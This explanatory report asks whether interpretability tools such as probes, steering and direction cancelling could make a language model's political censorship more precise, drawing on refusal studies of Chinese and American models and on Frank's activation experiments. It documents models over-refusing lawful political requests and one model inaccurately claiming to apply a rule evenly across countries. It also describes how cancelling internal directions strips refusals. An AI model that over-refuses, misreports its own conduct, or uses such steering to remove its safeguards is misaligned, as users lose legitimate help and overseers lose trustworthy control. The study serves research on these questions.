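# Could understanding a language model's internal features make censorship of its outputs more precise?

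## What are internal features, and what would precise censorship be?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Developers limit what their models will write. Most commercial chatbots decline to explain how to make a bomb, and Chinese ones also decline to discuss a range of political subjects. Developers have enforced these limits mainly by training models on approved answers and by screening the text that goes in and comes out. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has added another way to do this. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that correspond to a subject, an attitude or the refusal of a request, and can read or change them while the model writes.

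*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that understanding a model and controlling it are closely related abilities. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says the people who can use them are mainly developers and researchers with access to the model's internals. Whoever has a tool that finds a concept inside a model and strengthens or weakens it can therefore use it for their own purposes. A developer could stop a model from helping with a chemical weapon without affecting ordinary chemistry, and a government could use the same method to stop it from discussing one massacre without affecting the rest of history. How far that is possible depends on what the model's internal features are and on what "precise" means for a restriction on speech.

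### From text to activations

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design of a language model. The program first cuts the prompt (the user's text) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Each block uses the lists it receives to compute new ones of the same length, mixing in information from other tokens. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. After the last block, a readout layer converts the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

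Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, and a single number seldom stands for anything a person would recognise, because meaning usually comes from combinations of them. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept or behaviour. Researchers often represent a feature by a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which one concept or behaviour varies. The examples in *From Weights to Activations* (2026) include sentiment, the language of a text, truthfulness and political ideology.

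For example, suppose a model's activations hold only two numbers, so that every prompt is a point on graph paper. Let the direction for the Tiananmen killings of 1989 be the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. We measure how strongly the concept is present in a prompt by multiplying the prompt's two numbers by the matching numbers in the arrow and adding the results. This score is called a projection. The question "What happened in Beijing in June 1989?" is at (5, 5) and scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The question "What is the weather like in Beijing in June?" is at (2, 1) and scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) derives both the detection and the manipulation of concepts from this link between the size of the projection and the strength of the concept.

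### Reading, changing and taking inventory

A probe is a small classifier trained to read from activations whether a concept is present. In the picture, a probe could flag "Tiananmen killings" whenever the score exceeds 5. To build a real one, an engineer collects prompts, labels those about the subject 1 and the rest 0, records the activations and fits a formula that predicts the label from them. Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. Their probes are more elaborate than a single arrow because some concepts spread over several directions and layers.

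Steering changes the activations while the model writes, by adding or subtracting a direction to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. For example, moving the point (5, 5) back five steps along the Tiananmen arrow subtracts (3, 4) and gives (2, 1), the same point as the question about the weather. The later blocks then work from activations that barely represent the killings. An operator can also add a direction for refusal, to make a model decline a question it would have answered. Conditional steering adds detection, so that the steering switches on only when the activations show that a chosen subject is present.

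Steering does not change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so an operator can apply it to one request and not to the next. Erasure alters the model so that it no longer holds, or can no longer use, its knowledge of a subject. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, which the developer always has. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has this access, because its developer has published the parameters for others to run, inspect and alter.

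A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what to look for, because it works without labels and people name its features afterwards. In our picture, it might find a second arrow, (0.8, −0.6), for the city of Beijing. The question about 1989 then breaks down into 7 units of "killings" and 1 of "Beijing", and the question about the weather into 2 of "killings" and 1 of "Beijing". A real autoencoder has thousands of features. The best-known is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in Claude. When they turned it up, Claude's answers kept coming back to the bridge.

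Using an inventory of features reduces accuracy somewhat. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 study of when AI agents decide to call outside tools, found that a probe on the raw activations classified better than one built on autoencoder features. The study still uses the autoencoder because it gives auditors evidence they can inspect. A censor who only wanted to catch a known subject would presumably choose the raw probe.

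All three tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), this means that simple probes can read concepts, moving an activation along a direction can change the output, and an activation is a sum of directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all are. Steering can often work even if only the weak version is true. But a feature's direction changes across layers and languages, which makes it harder for a censor to apply one rule in Mandarin, English and Uyghur.

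Directions also overlap. In the picture, the two arrows are at right angles, so the subtraction left "Beijing" at 1. If the Beijing arrow had been (1, 0), the same step would have reduced its score from 5 to 2, so suppressing the killings feature would also have weakened the Beijing feature. Real models store many features in overlapping space, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds a related problem: a direction that researchers compute from limited examples can also capture whatever else those examples have in common. If every training prompt about the killings mentions students, the direction will partly represent students.

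### Restriction, safety refusal and censorship

A restriction is any limit that someone enforces on what a model will say, justified or not. It can be a refusal, in which the model openly declines to help, or reframing, in which the model answers but replaces facts with an approved account, an omission or a change of subject. A safety refusal is a refusal that serves to prevent harm. Censorship is a restriction that keeps information or opinion from users who have a fair claim to it.

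Researchers do not agree on what "censorship" means. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, use the word for restrictions in general and leave the verdict to the observer's values. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, define it as a refusal that stems from the political sensitivity of the prompt. Their definition can be measured, but it gives odd results. It includes a refusal to help rig a vote count, which is hardly censorship, and excludes a drug maker's chatbot that hides a side effect for commercial reasons from people with every claim to know about it. Yadav and colleagues also leave reframing out of their study, although *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counts omissions and evasive answers among the typical forms of censorship. Defining censorship as withholding information from people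 with a fair claim to it avoids these problems, but someone has to decide which claims are fair.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out a test for restrictions on expression that applies to every government. It interprets article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information as well as the right to speak. A restriction must be based on a law and serve one of a few listed aims, such as the rights of others, national security or public order. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and so no broader than its aim requires. The state has to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

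This standard is an imperfect fit for chatbots. The comment predates them, China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and the covenant applies to companies only through the state's duty to protect people from private interference. For companies, Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, propose an additional test, under which a restriction is clear misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it.

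A recipe for a nerve agent is about as directly dangerous as text can be, since a reader who follows it ends up with a weapon. A refusal limited to the synthesis steps is a safety refusal. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing, the libertarian objection that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody requires Microsoft to check Word documents for harmful content. That objection seems stronger against sweeping filters than against a refusal this narrow. Refusing to explain how sarin affects the body, or what happened in the Tokyo subway in 1995, would be overbroad by the committee's test.

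In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square, and the authorities have suppressed discussion of it ever since. Chinese rules of August 2023 give a restriction on the subject some legal basis, because they prohibit AI-generated content that threatens national unity or social stability. But the restriction lacks the connection to a threat, since a date, an account of the troops and an estimate of the dead don't help anyone hurt people. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states may not impose general bans even on mistaken opinions about past events, and by that standard the restriction is censorship. The Committee's paragraph on this is also relevant to Western law. Its footnote refers to "memory laws", a label for statutes such as those that several European countries use to punish the denial of historical atrocities. A restriction that enforces such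 a law may pass the test if the speech incites hatred, but not merely because the opinion is false.

Whether a pamphlet against a living ruler is protected depends on what it says. The UN Human Rights Committee lists pamphlets among the protected forms of expression. It also holds that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and that insult alone does not justify a penalty. A text that calls on a president to resign is therefore protected, but one that urges readers to kill him is not. A Turkish case from July 2025 is less clear. A court blocked some content from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over alleged insults to President Erdogan and others. The Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the authorities relied on about 50 posts and on laws that carry up to four years in prison. Critics say such laws stifle dissent, while the government says they protect the dignity of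 the office. AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a pro-government channel that described the posts as vulgarities about Erdogan and his late mother. The committee's comment counts against special protection for a head of state's honour, but the committee also prefers restricting specific content to banning whole systems, so removing the listed posts is easier to defend than blocking Grok itself.

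An engineer would build a probe for any of these subjects in the same way, by collecting prompts, labelling them and fitting the formula. Neither the labels nor the resulting direction shows why anyone wanted to detect the subject. Cyberey and Evans call their own steering method "agnostic to the purpose". Whether a restriction is justified depends on facts outside the model: what a reader could do with the answer, who ordered the restriction and whether users can challenge it. An inspector with full access to the activations could establish that a model detects questions about 1989 and suppresses the answers, but could not determine from the activations whether the suppression was justified.

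### Two senses of precision

Over-blocking means restricting answers the rule was not meant to cover, and under-blocking means letting through answers it was meant to stop. A filter is precise, in the statistical sense, if most of what it blocks is what it was built to block. This is surprisingly hard to achieve for rare subjects.

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 concern the banned subject. A filter catches 900 of these, but it has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it also blocks 9,990 of the other 999,000 prompts. Only about 8% of its 10,890 blocks are correct. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the filter blocks 999 other prompts and about 47% of its blocks are correct. To reach 90%, the rate has to fall to about 0.01%. The original filter does so poorly because the subject is rare. If 100,000 of the million prompts concerned the subject, about 91% of that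 filter's blocks would be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. Cyberey and Evans measured how often eight open-weight chat models refused requests before any steering. On ordinary harmless requests, the average probability of refusal was between 1% and 3%. On safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, it ranged from 2% to 39%. These are small models, and the newer ones did better (32% for Llama 2, 7% for Llama 3.1). Still, the gap between the two sets of prompts suggests that false alarms are more common near the forbidden subject. In the two-dimensional picture, a question about the student protest at Tiananmen in May 1919 might score 5.5 and trigger a probe with a cut-off of 5. Raising the cut-off to 6 would spare that question but would also let through some of the vaguer questions about 1989.

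A low error count doesn't make a restriction legitimate. A filter that blocked every question about the killings of 1989 and nothing else would make no errors, but it would still be censorship. A filter for nerve agents that also blocked questions about pesticides would have a legitimate aim, even though it would unfairly block many farmers.

Precision can also mean being able to choose which claims, users and kinds of answer a restriction affects, which error counts do not measure. A censor might allow discussion of the 1989 protests and suppress only the number of dead. Yadav and colleagues show a related selectivity in Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which refused a question sensitive in China but answered a similar one about France. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor that steers a model towards refusal for minors and towards compliance for business clients, much as some search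 engines offer different safety settings. A vendor could also vary the steering by the user's country.

Even a single model can give different kinds of answer. The project page for Cyberey and Evans's paper *Steering the CensorShip* reproduces replies from a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. When asked what happened in China on June 4, 1989, the model apologised and said it could not answer. When asked for arguments that Taiwan should break from China, it stated, without apologising, that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China. A count of refusals would include only the first reply, so error rates based only on refusals understate how much a restriction has changed the model's answers.

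## How are language models censored today?

Developers can restrict a model by choosing its training data, fine-tuning it, writing the instructions that accompany each conversation, and screening its inputs and outputs. None of these methods requires examining the model's activations, so a method based on internal features would have to make fewer mistakes than they do to be worth a censor's effort.

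### Filtering the training data

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes an enormous amount of text. If the developer removes a subject from that text, the model will know little about it. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires developers to screen training data in two rounds. The developer must first sample each source, such as a website or a dataset, and exclude the whole source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. The developer must then filter everything that remains, using keywords, classifiers or human checks.

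The first round of filtering is crude because it can remove a whole forum. If 600 of a forum's 10,000 posts break the rules, the developer loses all 10,000, including 9,400 acceptable ones. A forum of the same size with 400 such posts stays in the dataset and loses only those 400, if the filter finds them.

Filtering is also slow to change, because pretraining a large model is too expensive to repeat whenever a new subject becomes sensitive. And a model that lacks information about a subject may make up an answer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu caution that such errors can come from blocking or simply from sparse training data.

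A government can influence training data by influencing what people publish, without giving developers any orders. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model extra pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it replied that this depends on the definition. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, similar patterns appeared across 37 countries. The researchers found no evidence that governments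 had set out to influence chatbots, so this is so far a bias in the answers rather than an enforced restriction.

### Fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example answers, some of which are refusals. The Chinese standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, training the model on it and testing again. At least one reviewer has to approve each piece of labelled safety data. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pretraining, but every change still requires staff and a new round of tests.

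The main difficulty is that fine-tuning works by example. A developer can train a model to refuse 500 questions about the 1989 killings, but the model then has to generalise to questions that weren't among the examples. The developer finds out by testing whether it generalises too far and refuses questions about any protest in Beijing, or not far enough and answers an unusually worded question about 1989.

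Restrictions that come from fine-tuning are part of the model's parameters, so every copy of the model has them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it (trained to imitate its answers). This suggests that the restrictions came from training and not only from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it again to weaken the restrictions.

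### Hidden instructions

Chatbot operators usually place a block of text, called a system prompt, before the user's message, where users normally don't see it. An operator can add a restriction within minutes, at almost no cost, by writing a line such as "Do not discuss the protests of 1989", and can use a different line for each country.

The model treats the instruction as ordinary text and has to interpret it. For example, it must decide whether a review of a novel set in Beijing in 1989 counts as discussing that year's protests. If the instruction is short, the model may decide differently from one conversation to the next. A longer instruction settles more cases, but the model has to process the extra text with every request. Users also sometimes persuade a chatbot to reveal its instructions.

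### Screening inputs and outputs

The last method adds a separate classifier and leaves the model unchanged. The classifier checks the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. Operators can update it without retraining the model, although it adds computation and some delay to each message. It covers only the operator's own service, so it doesn't apply when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

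In manual tests, Pan and Xu found restrictions on individual responses, whole conversations and user accounts. On Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, certain prompts triggered a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. A prompt flagged by mistake could therefore make the user lose unrelated work.

Censorship sometimes blocks harmless questions. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They guess that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong made the subject look political. It is unclear whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusal.

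### What regulators ask for

China's Interim Measures of August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image, among much else. Pan and Xu explain that providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before release. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration by November 2025.

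The national standard, in force since that same month, is more specific and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. It defines these outputs as what the model itself produces, before any other processing, so a developer can't meet the requirement by adding a filter afterwards. This gives developers a reason to build restrictions into the model's parameters, where they also affect foreign users of open-weight models.

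The standard also limits over-blocking. A service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". A developer therefore can't comply by refusing everything that sounds political, and has a reason to censor precisely. The clause contains no percentages, but under Chinese test rules, a model should reportedly refuse at least 95% of the forbidden test questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones.

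If a model just met the reported quotas on a test with equal numbers of forbidden and permitted questions, 95% of its refusals would be correct. At the same rates, the service from the previous section, with 1,000 forbidden prompts in a million, would make 950 correct refusals and 49,950 mistaken ones, so only about 2% of its refusals would be correct. The real share would be higher if the permitted test questions are close to the forbidden subjects, because everyday prompts would then cause fewer mistaken refusals than the test does.

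CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear whether companies will follow the standard, given the rush to develop new models. The penalties may also encourage companies to block too much, since they have more to fear from letting forbidden content through than from refusing a harmless question. But the regulator does seem to care about accuracy. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which praises two companies for improving "the accuracy of blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content".

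In the US, President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" applies to models that federal agencies buy, so a company that ignores it risks losing government business. A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, would reach beyond government purchases. In its notice, the FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological aims. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the agency's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Companies could avoid liability by disclosing their aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect.

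In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), the campaign group Free Press calls the FTC's proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, complains that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. A duty to disclose is much milder than a ban, because every answer remains available. The proposal is more worrying when officials decide which answers are distorted, since a government could then treat an accurate but unwelcome account of history as deception. But a rule against secret steering, if applied evenly, would also cover an American company that quietly suppressed criticism of a foreign ruler.

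### What outside tests have found

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from blocked Wikipedia pages. Of the four Chinese models, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

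Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models' refusals could reflect Chinese training data rather than government rules. Switching from Chinese to English made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap between the two groups also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which it shouldn't have if the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, the Chinese model most willing to answer, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, though its academic origins may explain its willingness. Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

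Pan and Xu also found that DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages about political figures. They found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience.

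The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides evidence about American models. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models, including Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, whose content decisions it reviews. The tests covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US), with four targets for each, such as a named leader or the government in general. The Board sent each model seven requests about each target, repeating every request five times, and got 13,524 usable answers. It sent all queries in English from an Australian address, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off.

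Two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for criticism. The models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. Models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places, and they refused over 90% of requests for material about violence wherever the target was.

Claude Sonnet 4, made by the American company Anthropic, had one of the widest gaps, refusing 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% about the restrictive ones. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping. When it refused a flyer about Turkey's President Erdogan, its reply included the claim that it applied the same rule to every political figure "regardless of country",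 which its other answers contradict. Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about the permissive places and 30% about the restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast from xAI refused no flyers or limericks.

Local law can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The Board could not determine the cause, but the possibilities it mentions include biased training data, side effects of safety training and deliberate restrictions. Its figures for individual models also warrant some caution. For example, according to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused no critical material, but a table lists a 25% refusal rate for that model on Taiwan.

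### How blunt are present methods?

The studies so far compare different subjects, so their results could reflect some other difference between those subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, each set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, and changing only the names of the cities and the government. Half the requests involve organising other people, such as running a petition campaign, and half only express an opinion. The requests are also split evenly between supporting and opposing the government.

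The table gives the share of requests that four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise more often than requests to express a view (59.7% compared with 32.6%). Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests to organise and 23.6% of requests to express an opinion. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors similarly left a good deal of harsh criticism online but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

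The models are much less selective than those censors. Across all three settings, they refused an average of 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, and the figure for China alone is presumably higher. They also refused about a quarter of the requests set abroad or in fictional places, which can hardly threaten the Chinese state. Since each setting has the same number of requests, only about 62% of the refusals concerned China. Even a censor who wanted to stop all political activity in China would have to count the other 38% as mistakes.

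Language models also refuse harmless prompts outside politics. The small chat models in the previous section, for example, refused safe questions that looked unsafe. Newer American models seem to do better, at least in politics. The ones that Liu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused almost nothing set outside China, while the older Claude Opus 4 had refused 47.5% of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. This comparison is rough because the two sets of requests differ. The newer models still refused 22.9% of lawful requests about China, which even their developers would probably consider over-blocking.

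Comparisons between whole groups of models are less reliable. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference was not statistically significant and vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The form of the restriction depends on the language of the request. When they repeated the petition-style requests in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

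Liu and colleagues also asked the four Chinese models to classify the same requests, rather than fulfil them, by how far each involved organising people. Doubao refused some of this work, but the other three correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. These three can therefore draw a distinction that they often don't apply when refusing requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be overly cautious because of the regulator, that safety training on other subjects may also have affected how the models treat these requests, or that the training data may be responsible. They could not tell which explanation was right because they saw only the models' answers.

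## What happens inside a model trained to censor?

Researchers can record an open-weight model's activations as well as its answers. They can use the activations to check whether a censored model detects a sensitive subject, whether it still encodes the facts, and what makes it refuse or give an official account once it has detected the subject.

### From recognising a subject to censoring it

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes censorship as a three-stage process. The model first detects the subject, meaning its activations for a question about the Tiananmen killings differ consistently from those for other questions. It then routes the subject to a policy it learned in training, such as refusing, giving the official account or simply answering. Finally, it writes the response.

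Detection takes a developer almost no extra work, because a language model already has to distinguish subjects to predict text. Fine-tuning adds the routing, which varies between developers. When Frank put the same sensitive questions to several models in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mostly gave the official line, while GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, mostly gave accurate answers. Yet a probe could read political sensitivity from the activations of both models.

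Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is Frank's main example of detection without routing. Probes could recognise political prompts from its activations, but it refused none of them in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. The example is weaker than Frank suggests, because these figures would not include reframed answers and because Frank left Yi out of the main results due to problems with the data.

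The three stages describe behaviour, and Frank concedes that a model with a different internal organisation could produce the same results. The evidence comes from nine open-weight models from five developers, with 3.8 to 9.4 billion parameters each. Frank wrote 24 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China and matched each with a control, a comparable factual question about something else. Another 32 prompts, ranging from neutral to provocative, were used to test the models' behaviour. Each of these has a Western counterpart. For example, a question about Tiananmen is paired with one about Kent State University, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970.

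### Why a perfect probe score proves nothing

For each model, Frank trained a probe to tell the 24 sensitive prompts from the 24 controls. Every probe scored 100% at every layer examined, but these scores alone are weak evidence that the models contain a detector for political sensitivity. When Frank randomly shuffled the "sensitive" and "control" labels, the probes for Qwen3-8B still scored 100%. Probes trained to separate prompts about food from prompts about technology also scored 100%.

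If three dots on a sheet of paper are not all in a row, and each is labelled "sensitive" or "control" at random, a straight line can always separate the two labels. With four dots this sometimes fails, but a third dimension fixes it, and each further dimension allows one more dot. An activation in Qwen3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe can fit practically any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts, and Frank had only 48. A perfect score on the training prompts therefore shows only that the probe had enough room to memorise their labels.

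Memorised labels don't help with new prompts. Frank's sensitive prompts cover six subjects: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Covid, and Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. In a second test, each probe learned from five of these subjects and then classified prompts about the sixth. In the eight models that Frank tested this way, average accuracy on the unseen subject was between 93.8% and 100%. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time on unseen prompts, no better than chance. So the models represent something that the six subjects have in common.

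The averages are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Accuracy falls from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini when measured over a band of middle and later layers fixed in advance. The other six models change by no more than about six percentage points. Some subjects, such as Hong Kong, have only a handful of prompts, so one mistake changes their accuracy a lot.

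It is less clear what the six subjects have in common for the model. The controls are about subjects unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe might do well just by detecting that a prompt is about China. A restriction that relied on that signal would be imprecise, because it would also affect questions about Chinese cooking. A comparison with harmless questions about China would help to settle whether this explanation is right. A follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), reports that the same keyword produced different scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation.

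Even a genuine signal for political sensitivity could be too general for a censor who wants to restrict a single subject. In a May 2026 write-up, Qwen3.5-9B, a newer Alibaba model, answered a question about Kosovo with the official line on Chinese territory. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, so the question may have resembled questions about Taiwan closely enough to trigger the same answer. This is a single example from an unreviewed, pseudonymous text produced with the help of AI.

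### Cancelling the political direction

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Frank cancelled the political direction in four models while they answered sensitive questions. If the direction plays a part in censorship, cancelling it should change the answers.

According to Frank, three of the models then answered accurately and one, Qwen3-8B, did not. The detailed results are less impressive. People sorted 32 answers from before the change and 32 from after it, pooled across models, and the table shows the number in each main category. It also includes 32 answers given after Frank cancelled the safety direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

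| Type of answer | No change | Political direction cancelled | Safety direction cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or off the subject | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Most of the 32 answers were already at least partly accurate before the political direction was removed, and removing it increased that number by four. Cancelling the safety direction increased it by five. The panel therefore gives little support to Frank's claim that removing the political direction "eliminates censorship".

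One reason for the small effect is that these models already refused few prompts. In a separate test with 48 prompts per model, GLM-4-9B refused five, Phi-4-mini three and DeepSeek-R1-7B two. Frank reports that cancelling the political direction ended the refusals, while cancelling unrelated directions, such as one for formality, did not reliably reduce them. But with so few refusals, chance plays a large role. In Phi-4-mini, interfering with the direction for sentiment at one layer raised the number of refusals from three to seven, a larger change than eliminating all three.

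Qwen3-8B refused more often. Cancelling its political direction stopped the refusals, but the model then almost never answered correctly. It wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao invited criticism of the party and then punished the critics. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that in this model the political direction encodes factual knowledge as well as sensitivity, so cancelling it also damages the model's recall of facts, such as that the Tiananmen events happened in Beijing in 1989.

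Another possible explanation is that setting the strength too high damaged the output and caused some of the wrong events. In Frank's formula, a strength of 1 cancels the concept by reducing the score along its direction to exactly zero. The experiments on Qwen3-8B used strengths from 2 to 20, so a prompt with a score of 7 would end up at −7 at the lowest strength and −133 at the highest. Frank notes that the text became less coherent at a strength of 20. However, cancelling the safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events.

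Frank also computed a direction from prompts about Tiananmen alone, and cancelling it reduced refusals on that subject from nearly all prompts to none. Cancelling a direction computed from eight subjects together reduced refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4% on the wider set of prompts. This suggests that no single direction controls how Qwen3-8B handles politics, and that a narrow subject may be easier to control than a broad one.

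However, the result for Tiananmen needs a cleaner test, because Frank chose the strength of the intervention partly on the same prompts used to measure its effect. A repeat experiment measured the effect on ten new prompts that had not been used to choose the strength. Frank presents it as confirmation because the model refused hardly any of them. But Qwen3-8B had refused none of those ten prompts before the intervention, so the experiment could not have shown a reduction in refusals.

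### Can political censorship change without affecting safety?

A developer might want a model to refuse more political questions without becoming more cautious about chemistry. A user who downloads the model might want to remove the political censorship but keep the refusals to help with weapons. Both changes would be easier if the political and safety directions were perpendicular, like the arrows for the killings and for Beijing in the two-number example.

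People usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Moving an activation five units along the political direction changes its political score by 5. The same move changes its safety score by only 0.3 if the cosine between the political and safety directions is 0.06, but by 4.65 if the cosine is 0.93.

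Frank measured this in five models. In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, the directions were nearly perpendicular at all the layers examined. In GLM-4-9B, their cosine was 0.93 in the early layers and fell to about zero in the later ones. When Frank computed the political direction from a broader set of prompts, the early cosine in GLM-4-9B was only 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few prompts. If the 0.93 figure is right for narrow subjects, a precise restriction could have more side effects on safety in this model than a broad one.

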